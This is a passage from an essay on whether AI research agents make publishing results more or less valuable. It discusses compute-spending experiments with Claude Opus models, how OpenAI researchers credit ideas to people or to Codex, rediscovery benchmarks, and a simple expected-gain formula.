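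Spending more on the same model may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent, though the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no improvement. Two results count against this prediction: the failed attempts in RECLAIM left most of their computing unused, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts for $282 a run. The prediction would be right if success on the same papers rose steeply with spending and smaller organizations took longer and longer to match the leading laboratories.

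A third possibility is that AI will make discovery so easy that publication matters less. For now, people supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Its researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

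Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' work for originality by having a model classify 540 official submissions. It found none with a major component new to the literature, and the same was true of the human experts' submissions. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined several published methods that nobody had put together before. Agents that work this way need other people to keep publishing, so cheaper research could initially make papers more valuable.

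To find out when papers stop helping agents much, researchers could give one group of agents a paper and another group only the question it answers. If both groups reached the result equally often, the paper would be adding little. Two benchmarks described in *NatureBench* (2026) already do part of this test. In FIRE-Bench, agents try to rediscover published findings from a broad question. AutoExperiment hides more and more of a paper's code to see whether agents can still recover the results. If agents come to need papers less, results that laboratories keep secret should also start to reappear elsewhere sooner and more often.

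The predictions could all be right for different organizations. In the formula A(1 − D), AI can raise both A, the chance that an organization can use a result, and D, the chance that it would have had the result anyway. The earlier example gave a small group an A of 0.05 and a D of 0, so its expected gain from publication was 0.05. If agents raised its A to 0.6, its expected gain would rise unless D also rose above about 0.92. A leading laboratory's A was already 0.95, so AI would mainly raise its D. If D went from 0.8 to 0.95, the laboratory's expected gain would fall from 0.19 to about 0.05. AI could therefore make publication more important to most organizations but less important to the leading laboratories.
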